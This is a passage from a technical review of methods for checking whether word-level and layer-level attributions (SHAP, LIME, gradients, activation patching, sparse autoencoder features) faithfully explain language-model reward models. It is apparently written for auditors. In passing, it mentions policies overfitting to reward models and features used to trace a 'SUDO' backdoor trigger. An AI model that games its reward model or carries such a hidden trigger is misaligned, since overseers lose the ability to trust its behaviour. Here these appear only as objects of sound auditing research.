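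The comparison with random words is the more important improvement. In a related experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the written reasoning of larger models and measured the effect with both ERASER's comprehensiveness and their own win rate. The two verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only comprehensiveness was positive. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the highlighted steps of its reasoning about film reviews gave a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of only 20%, so random steps usually mattered more.

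### How many words remain

A comparison is fair only if every method keeps the same number of words. In some newer tests, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to between 0 and 1. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a method that gives high values to most words keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that random attributions kept 80 words of a film review on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random attributions also had the better sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.089.

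They correct this by raising all the attributions $s_i$ of a method to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, if four words have attributions of 0.81, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.25, 51% of the text is kept on average. With $\alpha=0.5$, the values become 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the share rises to 70%, but the ranking of the words stays the same.

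After this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency score for both language models tested. In the test that removes the important words, however, random attributions did slightly better than attention and two other methods on Llama. On short film reviews, most methods outperformed random attributions only when at least half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest. Either way, an auditor who keeps only the top 20% of words should repeat the test with larger shares.

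### Adapting the test to a reward model

A reward model's score can take the place of $s$ in the retention formula. Suppose a full response scores 4.0, an empty response to the same prompt scores 1.0, and the highlighted words alone score 2.5. Then

$$\text{retention}=\frac{2.5-1.0}{4.0-1.0}=0.5$$

The arbitrary level of the scores cancels in both differences. If random sets of the same number of words score 2.2 on average, they retain 0.4 of the score, so the explanation, which retains 0.5, is only slightly better than chance.

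The formula fails when the empty response scores about as well as the real one, or better. A reward model that has learned to prefer refusals, for instance, might well score an empty response above a harmful answer. More invented numbers show what happens:

| Full response | Empty response | Highlighted words alone | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 15 |
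| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the formula divides by 0.1, and one such case can dominate an average over many responses. In the last two rows, the denominator is negative, so a lower score for the highlighted words produces a higher retention. An explanation that correctly lists the words with the most positive effect would then get a lower retention than random words.

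An auditor can avoid the empty response by using a preference pair. Suppose the reward model scores two responses to the same prompt 4.0 and 2.8. The gap of 1.2 points corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that people prefer the first. The auditor computes attributions for this gap and removes the highlighted words from the first response. Its score falls to 3.1, which narrows the gap to 0.3 points and lowers the predicted chance to 57%. The highlighted words seem to account for 0.9 points. But if removing the same number of random words from this response lowers its score by 0.7 points on average, only 0.2 points are due to the choice of words.

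Removing words is a more convincing test when the damage to the text would push the score in the opposite direction from the one the attribution predicts. Suppose the attribution indicates that the reward model deducts points for certain words in the second response. Removing them should raise that response's score, whereas damage to the text would normally lower it. If the score rises, the damage is unlikely to be the reason.

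### A protocol and its limits

An auditor could put these pieces together as follows:

1. Collect at least 200 pairs of responses that the policy might write. Before looking at any results, fix the attribution settings and the shares of words to alter, such as 10%, 20% and 50%.
2. Explain the gap between the two scores, and write down whether altering the highlighted words should narrow or widen it.
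3. Alter those words by deletion and by infill, and record the change in points.
4. Do the same with 50 random sets of equally many words from the same response. Count a tie as half a win.
5. Repeat the test with a ranking that ignores the reward model, such as the rarest words first.
6. Report the win rate and the average advantage in points separately for deletion and infill. If they lead to different verdicts, treat the attribution as unconfirmed.

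With 200 pairs, a useless attribution will have a win rate between about 43% and 57% in 95% of audits, so a result of 55% deserves little weight. The fifth step is needed because random words are easy to beat. Many words in an English text are function words such as "the" and "of", so a method that always highlights nouns and adjectives could beat a random selection without reflecting anything about the reward model. Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector as a similar control for images. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, and auditors could include the completed checklist with their results.

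An attribution that passes has identified words that matter more than others under these two ways of damaging the text, but the test doesn't show which property of those words matters. If removing "I'm so sorry to hear that" lowers the score, the reward model may be responding to the apology, the sympathy or the informal tone. Basu and Chakraborty call their test behavioural because, unlike activation patching, it doesn't examine the calculation inside the model.

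A correct attribution can also fail the test. With the earlier reward model that gives 0.01 points per word, removing any 20 words lowers the score by 0.2 points, so the highlighted words tie with every random set. The original ICE formula counts only outright wins, so the win rate would be 0% and the attribution would look worse than random. Counting ties as half a win gives 50%, which is fairer but would still lead an auditor to discard an attribution that correctly reflected the reward for length.

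## SHAP and LIME applied to the reward models of language models

Researchers often compute SHAP and LIME values for language reward models to improve training rather than to audit the models. A reward model scores only complete responses, so a policy that has written 200 words receives one number, with no indication of how much each word contributed to it. If an attribution method divides that number among the words correctly, the policy may learn faster. An auditor might therefore infer from better training results that the attributions were probably faithful.

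### Training policies on attributions

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, compute a SHAP or LIME value for each token of a response, with a placeholder standing in for missing tokens. In their worked example, the response "I like apples" scores 2.1, and the Shapley values of the three words are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. A softmax turns the values $\phi_i$ into positive shares that add up to 1, and token $i$ receives

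$$r_i=w\,r(x,y)\,\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

The rest of the score, $(1-w)\,r(x,y)$, comes at the end of the response. In the basic experiments, $w$ is 0.8. The softmax already changes the attributions somewhat. The three words have 15%, 29% and 56% of the total Shapley value before the softmax, and 21%, 29% and 50% after it. For real responses, Koo and colleagues save time by computing Owen values, which treat groups of neighbouring words as blocks. They describe Owen values as equal to Shapley values, but in general Owen values are only an approximation.

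They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two datasets. For the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the reward model had 3 billion. For UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the policy had 3 billion and the reward model had 1 billion. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, adjusted for length. "Score" is the reward model's average score on test prompts.

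| Reward used in training | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% |
| Divided by SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% |
| Divided by LIME | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% |
| SHAP and LIME with tuned weights | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% |

For the last row, Koo and colleagues tuned the weights of SHAP, LIME and the plain score with Bayesian optimization, a search that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting. It ran 25 short training trials and favoured the weights that led to the highest reward on validation prompts. When they also included the reward model's attention weights, the win rates fell to 51.00% and 59.64%. They suspect that 25 trials were too few for the larger search. Because the search selects weights by the reward they produce, a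 combination can do well without matching what the reward model computes.

### Why better training is weak evidence of faithfulness

On HH-RLHF, SHAP raised the win rate by 5.3 points and LIME raised it by 5.7. On UltraFeedback, LIME raised it by 1.6 points and SHAP lowered it by 3.8. If the gain on HH-RLHF is evidence that SHAP is faithful, the loss on UltraFeedback is evidence that it isn't. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, so the standard error is about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50% and about 2.5 points for the difference between two such rates. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty, and the table gives only one figure per condition.

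The reward model's scores also fit poorly with the idea that SHAP gave the policy more accurate information about what the reward model rewards, since that should have raised the trained policy's score. On HH-RLHF, the score fell slightly while the win rate rose, and on UltraFeedback the score rose while the win rate fell. Koo and colleagues interpret the HH-RLHF result as a sign that the policy overfitted less to the reward model. That is possible, but inaccurate attributions could have the same effect by guiding the policy less effectively towards high scores.

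Koo and colleagues also prove, by treating the division as potential shaping, as in the corridor example, that dividing the score in this way leaves the best policy unchanged. Their potential for a half-written response is the sum of the attributions of the words so far. But a word's attribution also depends on how the response ends, so this sum isn't strictly a function of the half-written response. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler argument for a similar method. The rewards for the words add up to the original score, so every policy has the same expected total reward as before.

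This argument does not require the attributions to be right. Suppose a policy can answer the question about South Africa's president with one of two names, which score 3 and 1:

| Response | Plain score at the end | Split by an attribution method | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyril Ramaphosa" | 0 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 4.1 − 1.1 |
| "Jacob Zuma" | 0 + 1 | 0.4 + 0.6 | −2.3 + 3.3 |

A policy that gives the first answer with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

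$$3p+1\,(1-p)=1+2p$$

in all three columns, so the best policy always answers "Cyril Ramaphosa". The penalty for moving away from the reference model is the same in each column too. A random number generator could produce new splits for every response, and the proof would still hold as long as the totals were right. The theorem reassures someone who wants to train a policy, but it gives an auditor no reason to believe the attributions.

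The split can affect how quickly and how reliably training approaches the best policy. PPO trains a network to predict the reward still to come at each token, which is easier when rewards arrive throughout the response. Koo and colleagues report that SHAP and LIME greatly reduced this network's error. But a split that ignores the content of the words might also reduce it.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already controlled for this in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They divided the score among tokens according to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, and compared the result with an even split, in which every token gets the same reward. Cao and colleagues used the same control for their Shapley values. The figures below are reward model scores. Chan and colleagues averaged theirs over training, while Cao and colleagues measured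 theirs on test prompts, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and task | Plain score | Even split | Split by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
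| Cao and colleagues, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In the third row, the even split achieved 86% of the gain from attention. Koo and colleagues adopted this setting for HH-RLHF, with the same models, but didn't include an even or random split, so part of their gain could come simply from rewarding every token.

The even split beat the plain score in three of the six rows. Its effect on film reviews and dialogue reversed between the two studies, although Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' implementation for both tasks. These rows allow a rough estimate of how much an auditor can learn about attributions from better training. Suppose the auditor thinks some attributions are equally likely to be faithful or worthless. If faithful attributions always improved training, and worthless ones did so half the time, as the even split did in these rows, an improvement would raise the probability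 that the attributions are faithful from 50% to only 67%.

### What the softmax removes

An auditor needs to know whether a word raises or lowers the score, and the softmax removes this information because all its shares are positive. Suppose an empty response scores 0, "Ramaphosa" has an attribution of +2 and "sorry" has one of −1, so the response scores 1. The softmax assigns 95% of that point to "Ramaphosa" and 5% to "sorry", so the policy receives a small reward for "sorry" even though the word lowered the score by 1.

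The result is worse when the score is negative. Subtracting 3 from every score changes no preference between responses. The empty response now scores −3 and the full response −2, so the attributions stay at +2 and −1. The softmax shares also stay the same, but they now divide a total of −2, so "Ramaphosa" receives −1.91 and "sorry" −0.09. Training can cope with this because only the total determines the best policy, but anyone who read these rewards as an explanation would conclude that the reward model strongly penalizes the correct name. An auditor using the method of Koo and colleagues should therefore take the SHAP or LIME values from before the softmax.

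Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights have a similar limit. Because the weights are never negative, the good and bad parts of a response get rewards of the same sign.

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, skips the softmax and keeps negative values. In one of their film reviews, "moving" receives +4.0, while "disturbing to sit through" receives negative credit. But SCAR sets the value of an empty response to zero instead of scoring it with the reward model, so any arbitrary offset in the model's scores is divided among the words. In a 20-word response, lowering all the scores by 3 points takes 0.15 from each word, so a word with a credit of +0.1 falls to −0.05. The signs are therefore reliable only if the reward model would score an empty response at about zero.

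### Three later methods and their controls

SCAR, *Grad2Reward* and a method from October 2026 train policies on rewards for single words or phrases. None of the three papers reports a comparison with random attributions or a test of whether changing a word moves the score as the word's attribution predicts.

SCAR has the most informative results of the three because it includes a comparison with an even split of the reward. On summaries, the even split accounts for only 0.08 of the 2.75 points that SCAR gained over the plain score, so where the reward falls clearly matters, at least on this task. However, the even split controls only for having rewards along the way. A stricter control would shuffle SCAR's values among the words of each response, which keeps their sizes and signs but removes any connection to particular words. Cao and colleagues also found that computing the values for phrases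 instead of single tokens cut GPU hours per thousand training steps from 48 to 7, with similar rewards. This is convenient for training, but an auditor would not know which word in a phrase mattered.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to decide whether a response meets a stated criterion, such as mentioning a side effect. The method computes gradient × input for the log-probability of the judge's verdict, with each token's embedding as the input, and applies a softmax to divide the reward among the tokens. A Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, when trained on the divided reward, compared with 39.5 when trained on the undivided reward.

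The only other attributions they tried were two measures of the gradient's size. They report that both improved on the undivided reward on all four benchmarks, but the baseline in that comparison has exactly the same four scores as the untrained model in their main results. Against the main results for the undivided reward, the two measures did better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two:

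| Reward used in training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Undivided | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Gradient size, sum of absolute values | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size, Euclidean length | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Gradient × embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Gradient × embedding still beat the undivided reward on all four, but some of the gain could come from the way the training formula favors early words. The formula credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response, and compares this sum with the average over all positions. If four words share one point evenly, their sums are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.625. Training then reinforces the first two words and discourages the last two, although all four have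 the same reward. This makes an even split particularly necessary as a control.

In October 2026, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, applied a similar idea to reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They estimate how much the score $R_s$ of step $s$ would change if padding replaced token $i$:

$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R_s\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

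Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ that of the padding token. Each token then receives the step's score plus a bonus, or a penalty if the score is negative:

$$R_i=R_s+\eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j|I_j|}\,R_s$$

with $\eta=0.5$. They tried several variants on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
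| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0% |
| Also the step's score, the same for every token | 50.6% |
| Also a bonus or penalty by signed attribution | 52.6% |
| Also a bonus by absolute attribution, as in the formula | 53.8% |

The second row is a good control, since it uses the same reward model without dividing the score within a step. This comparison makes the gain of 3.2 points in the last row rather surprising, because in a step of 100 tokens the bonuses add up to half of one token's basic reward, or 0.5% of the total. Giving bonuses of the same sizes to random tokens would show whether it matters which tokens receive them.

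The last two rows are the most direct evidence against using training gains to judge faithfulness. Both use the same attributions, but training worked better without the signs, and an auditor needs the signs. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms may not balance within a step. Someone who chose between the two by training results would choose the less informative one. The baseline also mattered. When the end-of-response marker replaced padding as the baseline, accuracy fell to 50.3%, slightly below the result with no division. Wu and colleagues could check their estimates directly by replacing tokens one at a time and scoring the step again, but they report only training results.

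A reward for a word can also be useful in training because it differs from the word's importance to the reward model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) estimates how much the reward would change if the policy became more likely to write a given token. If the policy already writes "Ramaphosa" after "Cyril" with probability 1, this credit is zero because the probability can't rise, but the reward model may still depend heavily on the name. The paper reports better results than with an undivided reward in four settings, and its ablations suggest that it matters which position gets which weight. These ablations come closer to the shuffled control that the other studies lack. But even a clear success there would show only that the weights are good for training this policy, and they would change with the policy even if the reward model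 stayed the same.

### Explaining a preference model from two examples

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, April 2026) used SHAP and LIME for something closer to an audit, to find out why a model trained on HH-RLHF prefers one response to another and whether it is biased. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models, first with the text alone and then with four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it contains a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model, a version of DeBERTa, chose the preferred response 72% of the time with the text alone and 83% with the extra inputs.

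They conclude from the explanations that the models respond to supportive language and safety in context, not to isolated keywords. The published explanations cover two pairs of responses. In one, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, and the rejected one begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake."

In the preferred response, "alcohol" has the largest SHAP value, +0.72, followed by "mindfulness" and "using" with +0.29 each. "Alcohol" is also positive in the rejected response, at +0.14. Oprea and Bâra attribute the high value to the corrective context in which the word appears, but a model that simply rewards repeating the conversation's topic could produce the same values. Replacing "alcohol" with "drinking", or adding the breathing advice to the rejected response, would help distinguish these explanations,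 but Oprea and Bâra report no such test.

Some of the values may also be artefacts of how the software groups words. The neighbouring words "using" and "mindfulness" have exactly the same SHAP value, and so do "deep" and "breaths". The software most likely calculated one value for each phrase and divided it evenly between the words. If so, the value for "using" is weak evidence of that word's own effect.

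In the other pair, which concerns pranks on a classmate, the preferred response suggests tricking a gullible person out of a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog poop. Every word listed in the LIME explanations has a negative weight. The weights don't support Oprea and Bâra's inference that the model finds hidden deception less objectionable than open humiliation. The most negative weight, −0.0035 for "gullible", belongs to the preferred response, and the listed weights add up to roughly −0.012 for each response. They are also tiny compared with the weights of up to 0.087 in the alcohol example, so LIME may have found hardly any effect of single words. And because each response has its own explanation, neither explanation accounts for the gap between the two scores.

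Oprea and Bâra tested the extra inputs by adding them one at a time. Toxicity helped most, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.80. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses. The improvement shows that toxicity helps a retrained model predict preferences, but the experiment doesn't test the SHAP and LIME values of words.

Oprea and Bâra look for bias mostly in the dataset. Preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and both groups contain refusals at almost the same rate. People's choices have a correlation of 0.017 with sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. They conclude that these weak tendencies can combine to amplify bias in the model. Amplification would mean that the model's scores depend on a feature such as length more strongly than people's choices do, so measuring it requires the model's scores.

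## Looking inside two reward models: attribution compared with intervention

The attributions discussed so far divide a score among words or other properties of a text. An auditor who has the model's weights can also divide the score among parts of the network, then replace one part's output and see how the score changes. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did both with two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. The parts with the largest attributions were mostly not the ones whose replacement changed the score most.

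### Dividing the score among layers

Both models have 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, a small network that processes each position in the text separately. That makes 64 components. Each of them adds its output, a vector of 4,096 numbers, to a running total called the residual stream, and later components take this total as their input. The reward head then multiplies the final total at the last token, $h$, by a fixed vector of weights $w$. Because $h$ is the sum of the token's embedding $c_0$ and the 64 outputs $c_i$, the score splits into one term per component:

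$$r=w^{\top}h+b=b+w^{\top}c_0+\sum_{i=1}^{64}w^{\top}c_i$$

The term $w^{\top}c_i$ is the attribution of component $i$. For a preference pair, Nadaf subtracts the rejected response's terms from the preferred response's, so the attributions add up to the gap between the two scores.

Before applying the reward head, Llama models divide $h$ by its overall size $\sigma$, which depends on all the components together. Nadaf omits this division from the formula, so the attributions don't add up exactly to the actual score. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already solved this problem for ordinary language models by fixing $\sigma$ at its value in the normal run and dividing every term by it, which makes the sum exact. ArmoRM needs a larger simplification. It rates a response on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, but Nadaf uses the plain average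 of the 19 weight vectors, so the attributions describe an average rating and not the score ArmoRM gives in use.

Nadaf computed these attributions for about 695 preference pairs per model. In each of the three main categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness), the last layer's MLP had one of the ten largest attributions in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models. On Skywork, the highest-ranked components were also nearly the same for every category. These results show an auditor where in the network the score is formed, but very little about what the model rewards.

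### Replacing one component's output

Activation patching replaces an internal signal in a network with the corresponding signal from another input. Nadaf ran the reward model on the preferred response but replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response. The later layers then ran as usual, and Nadaf recorded the change in score. Repeating this for every component gives 64 effects to compare with the 64 attributions.

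The two measures differ because an attribution counts only what a component sends straight to the reward head, while patching also includes everything that later components do differently as a result. McGrath and colleagues call these the direct effect and the total effect. In an invented reward model, suppose an early component detects an apology and outputs 1, which the reward head ignores. A middle component multiplies this by 3 and adds the result to the score. A last component takes the middle one's output and subtracts two thirds of it. A response with an apology then gets 3 − 2 = 1 point, and one without gets 0. Patching from the response without an apology gives:

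| Component | Attribution | Drop in score when patched |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 |
| Last | −2 | −2 |

Patching the early component removes the signal that the later components need to add or subtract points, so the entire 1 point disappears, even though this component's attribution is zero. Patching the middle component removes its 3 points but also the 2 points that the last component would have subtracted, so the net loss is 1 point. Both columns are correct, but they have to agree only for the last component, because nothing comes after it.

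McGrath and colleagues measured total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. When an attention layer in the middle of the model was removed, changes in later components made up for roughly 70% of what was lost. This compensation is the "Hydra effect" in the paper's title.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains this compensation much as the example above does. The later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when something breaks, and removing the signal removes their opposition. In four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream neurons and similar units tested responded roughly in proportion to how much of the signal remained, and 52 of these opposed the signal in this way. The size of a patching effect therefore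 depends on how far the replacement differs from the original. In the example, replacing the middle component's 3 with 1.5 instead of 0 would lower the score by half a point. An auditor who patches from a different rejected response can get a different effect size from the same reward model.

### Six preference pairs

Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their attributions and by the size of their patching effects, and calculated the rank correlation between the two:

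| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation in this table comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category. The comparison therefore used six pairs, three per model, although other parts of the paper used about 695 per model. Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, but the significance tests use the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show that another pair would give a similar result. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment tests specific examples and not the population, but still considers the overall conclusion robust. Patching all the components for one pair took about 30 minutes, so 200 pairs would have taken around 100 hours on one graphics processor, which is feasible for a serious audit.

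The correlation for a single pair can also change a lot with the measure used. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation was +0.125, but the ordinary correlation of the values, which a few extreme components can dominate, was +0.42. The PyPI page where Nadaf distributes the *reward-lens* software describes the correlations as "never positive", which is true of the two means but not of all six pairs.

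On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest attributions were for the last MLP (5.60 points), the second-to-last (1.90) and the third-to-last (0.91). The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09), while the late MLPs had effects near zero. On the correctness pair, however, the three largest patching effects came from attention parts in the middle of the network.

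### Why the last layer shows no effect

Nadaf explains the near-zero effects of the late MLPs by redundancy, since other paths can compensate when one component changes. Redundancy can't explain the result for the final MLP, because only the division by $\sigma$ and the reward head come after it, and neither can compensate. If a component in that position has an attribution of 5.60, replacing its output should change the score by 5.60 points, apart from the effect of the division. McGrath and colleagues found that attribution and intervention disagreed in most layers but were correlated in the late ones, as one would expect.

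A likelier explanation is that the software copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response ends at token 200 and the rejected one at token 150, the software leaves the last 50 positions unchanged. The reward head uses only token 200, and no attention layer after the final MLP can move information there from earlier positions. Patching the final MLP would therefore have exactly zero effect, whatever the reward model had learned. Other late components would also look less important than they are, which would lower the correlation.

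Nadaf doesn't report the lengths of the six pairs, so we can't be sure this happened. An auditor can avoid the problem by using responses that have the same number of tokens and differ in one word or phrase. If the final MLP's patching effect still differed greatly from its attribution, the auditor should check the software for errors before drawing conclusions about the model.

Another intervention in the same paper has the opposite problem, because its result was almost bound to agree with the attribution. Nadaf estimated a direction $v$ in the residual stream for each of six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, by averaging differences between contrasting examples. Adding a multiple $\alpha v$ to the stream changed Skywork's score linearly. But the software makes this change at the final layer by default, where the formula for the score already implies a change of $\alpha\,w^{\top}v$.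 The reported slopes fit this, since each is between 2.8 and 3 times the concept's alignment with $w$. "Confidence" and "hedging" are nearly opposites, yet they raised the score by almost the same amount (0.766 and 0.711 points per unit), so their directions probably share something that neither label describes.

### Patching can break the model too

An effect of 30.31 points for the first MLP is suspiciously large, because the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 points on average. If patching merely made the preferred response more like the rejected one, the effect should be about the size of that gap.

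The first MLP processes each position almost directly after the embedding, so its output depends heavily on which word is there. If one response has "Ramaphosa" where the other has "recently", the patched stream at that position contains the embedding of one word and the first MLP's output for the other. When the responses are worded differently, this happens at nearly every position, and all the later layers receive garbled input. The large effect probably shows that a reward model can't score a response properly without information about its words. It isn't evidence that the first MLP contains the preference. A simple control would patch in activations from an unrelated response with the same score as the preferred one. If the score still changed by about 30 points, the effect would have little to do with what the reward model prefers.

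Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching creates states that never occur naturally. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that repeated swaps eventually produce such states for almost any shape of distribution, and they found unnatural states in language models under three common types of intervention. These states are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate, even when the output is what the researcher expected.

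*reward-lens* includes a check based on this work, which flags a patched activation if it lies more than a distance of 2 from the average natural one. The distance is computed over all 4,096 dimensions, so if natural activations follow a normal distribution, their typical distance from the average is $\sqrt{4096}=64$, and the default setting would flag practically everything. The software then labels a flagged state harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original gap, so it would also label correct findings of large effects harmful. The paper reports no results from this check.

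Patching therefore has the same weakness as deleting words. It shows that forcing a component into a particular state changes the score, but not that this state plays any part in ordinary scoring. A low correlation between attribution and patching does not prove that the error lies in the attribution.

### What this means for word attributions

The main cause of the disagreement does not apply to word attributions. A layer's attribution leaves out everything that happens in later layers, but SHAP, LIME and gradients all estimate how a word affects the network's final output. Nadaf's correlations are therefore not evidence that SHAP would rank a response's words wrongly.

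Attribution patching is a closer comparison. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of activation patching, and the gradient includes effects through later layers. If patching changes a component's activation by $\delta$ and $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, the estimate is $g^{\top}\delta$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with actual patching in language models. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. For Llama-3.1-8B, the kind of model Skywork's reward model is built on, the average error for the five most important components was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a third. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate.

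They trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, meaning that the slope changes on the way from the old activation to the new one. Their correction adds a second-order term:

$$\Delta\approx g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives, and the extra term requires one more backward pass through the network. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the 20% errors on Llama to between 4% and 7%, but the 53% error fell only to 49%.

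The earlier "perhaps" example shows how this could apply to text. With three occurrences, the gradient was −1, and deleting all three means $\delta=-3$, so the gradient alone predicts a 3-point rise in the score. The second derivative is also −1, so the correction is $\tfrac12\cdot(-1)\cdot 9=-4.5$, and the corrected prediction is a fall of 1.5 points. This is exactly right because the curve in the example is quadratic. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the correction to the original estimate as a warning sign, and recommend a closer look when it exceeds 0.3. Here it is 1.5. In one small model, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Zhang and Wang tested the ratio only on internal components, but an auditor could also calculate it for word embeddings.

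### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Layers are poor units for an audit because each one does many things at once. The features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to trace the "SUDO" trigger, may be better units. The autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from the list:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

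TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one recognisable thing, such as insults or arithmetic.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, around such features. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attached a trained encoder and computed the score directly from the features:

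$$r=\sum_i z_i w_i$$

Going by its settings, the largest SARM model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The attribution of a feature is $z_iw_i$, and setting the feature to zero changes the score by exactly this amount, because the model does no further computation after the sum. Attribution and intervention therefore agree by design. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters, so the more transparent design did not make it less accurate.

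The arithmetic is exact, but the auditor still has to know what each feature means. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading passages that activate each feature, and its descriptions may be plausible but wrong. It describes feature 60427, which has a positive weight, as covering communication, privacy and ethical considerations. But one of the feature's three published passages is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. The reward model might be rewarding polite endings, a spurious cue that an audit should find. An auditor could test this by adding the closing line to responses on unrelated subjects.

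Zhang and colleagues tested one feature by intervention, multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset by a constant. On another dataset, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the other scores hardly changed. By the formula, changing the weight can affect only responses in which the feature is active, so the test mainly confirms that the feature is active in preferred responses to safety prompts and largely inactive in the others. This supports the label, but the feature could still be responding to a cue common to safe responses, such as the wording of refusals.

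Replacing SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the benchmark score only from 73.6 to 68.4. Most of SARM's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on the features the autoencoder learned, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that those features are interpretable. SARM also can't be used to audit an existing reward model, because it has to be trained as a new one. An auditor can instead train an autoencoder on the existing model's activations, but the reconstruction is imperfect and may omit part of what determines the score.

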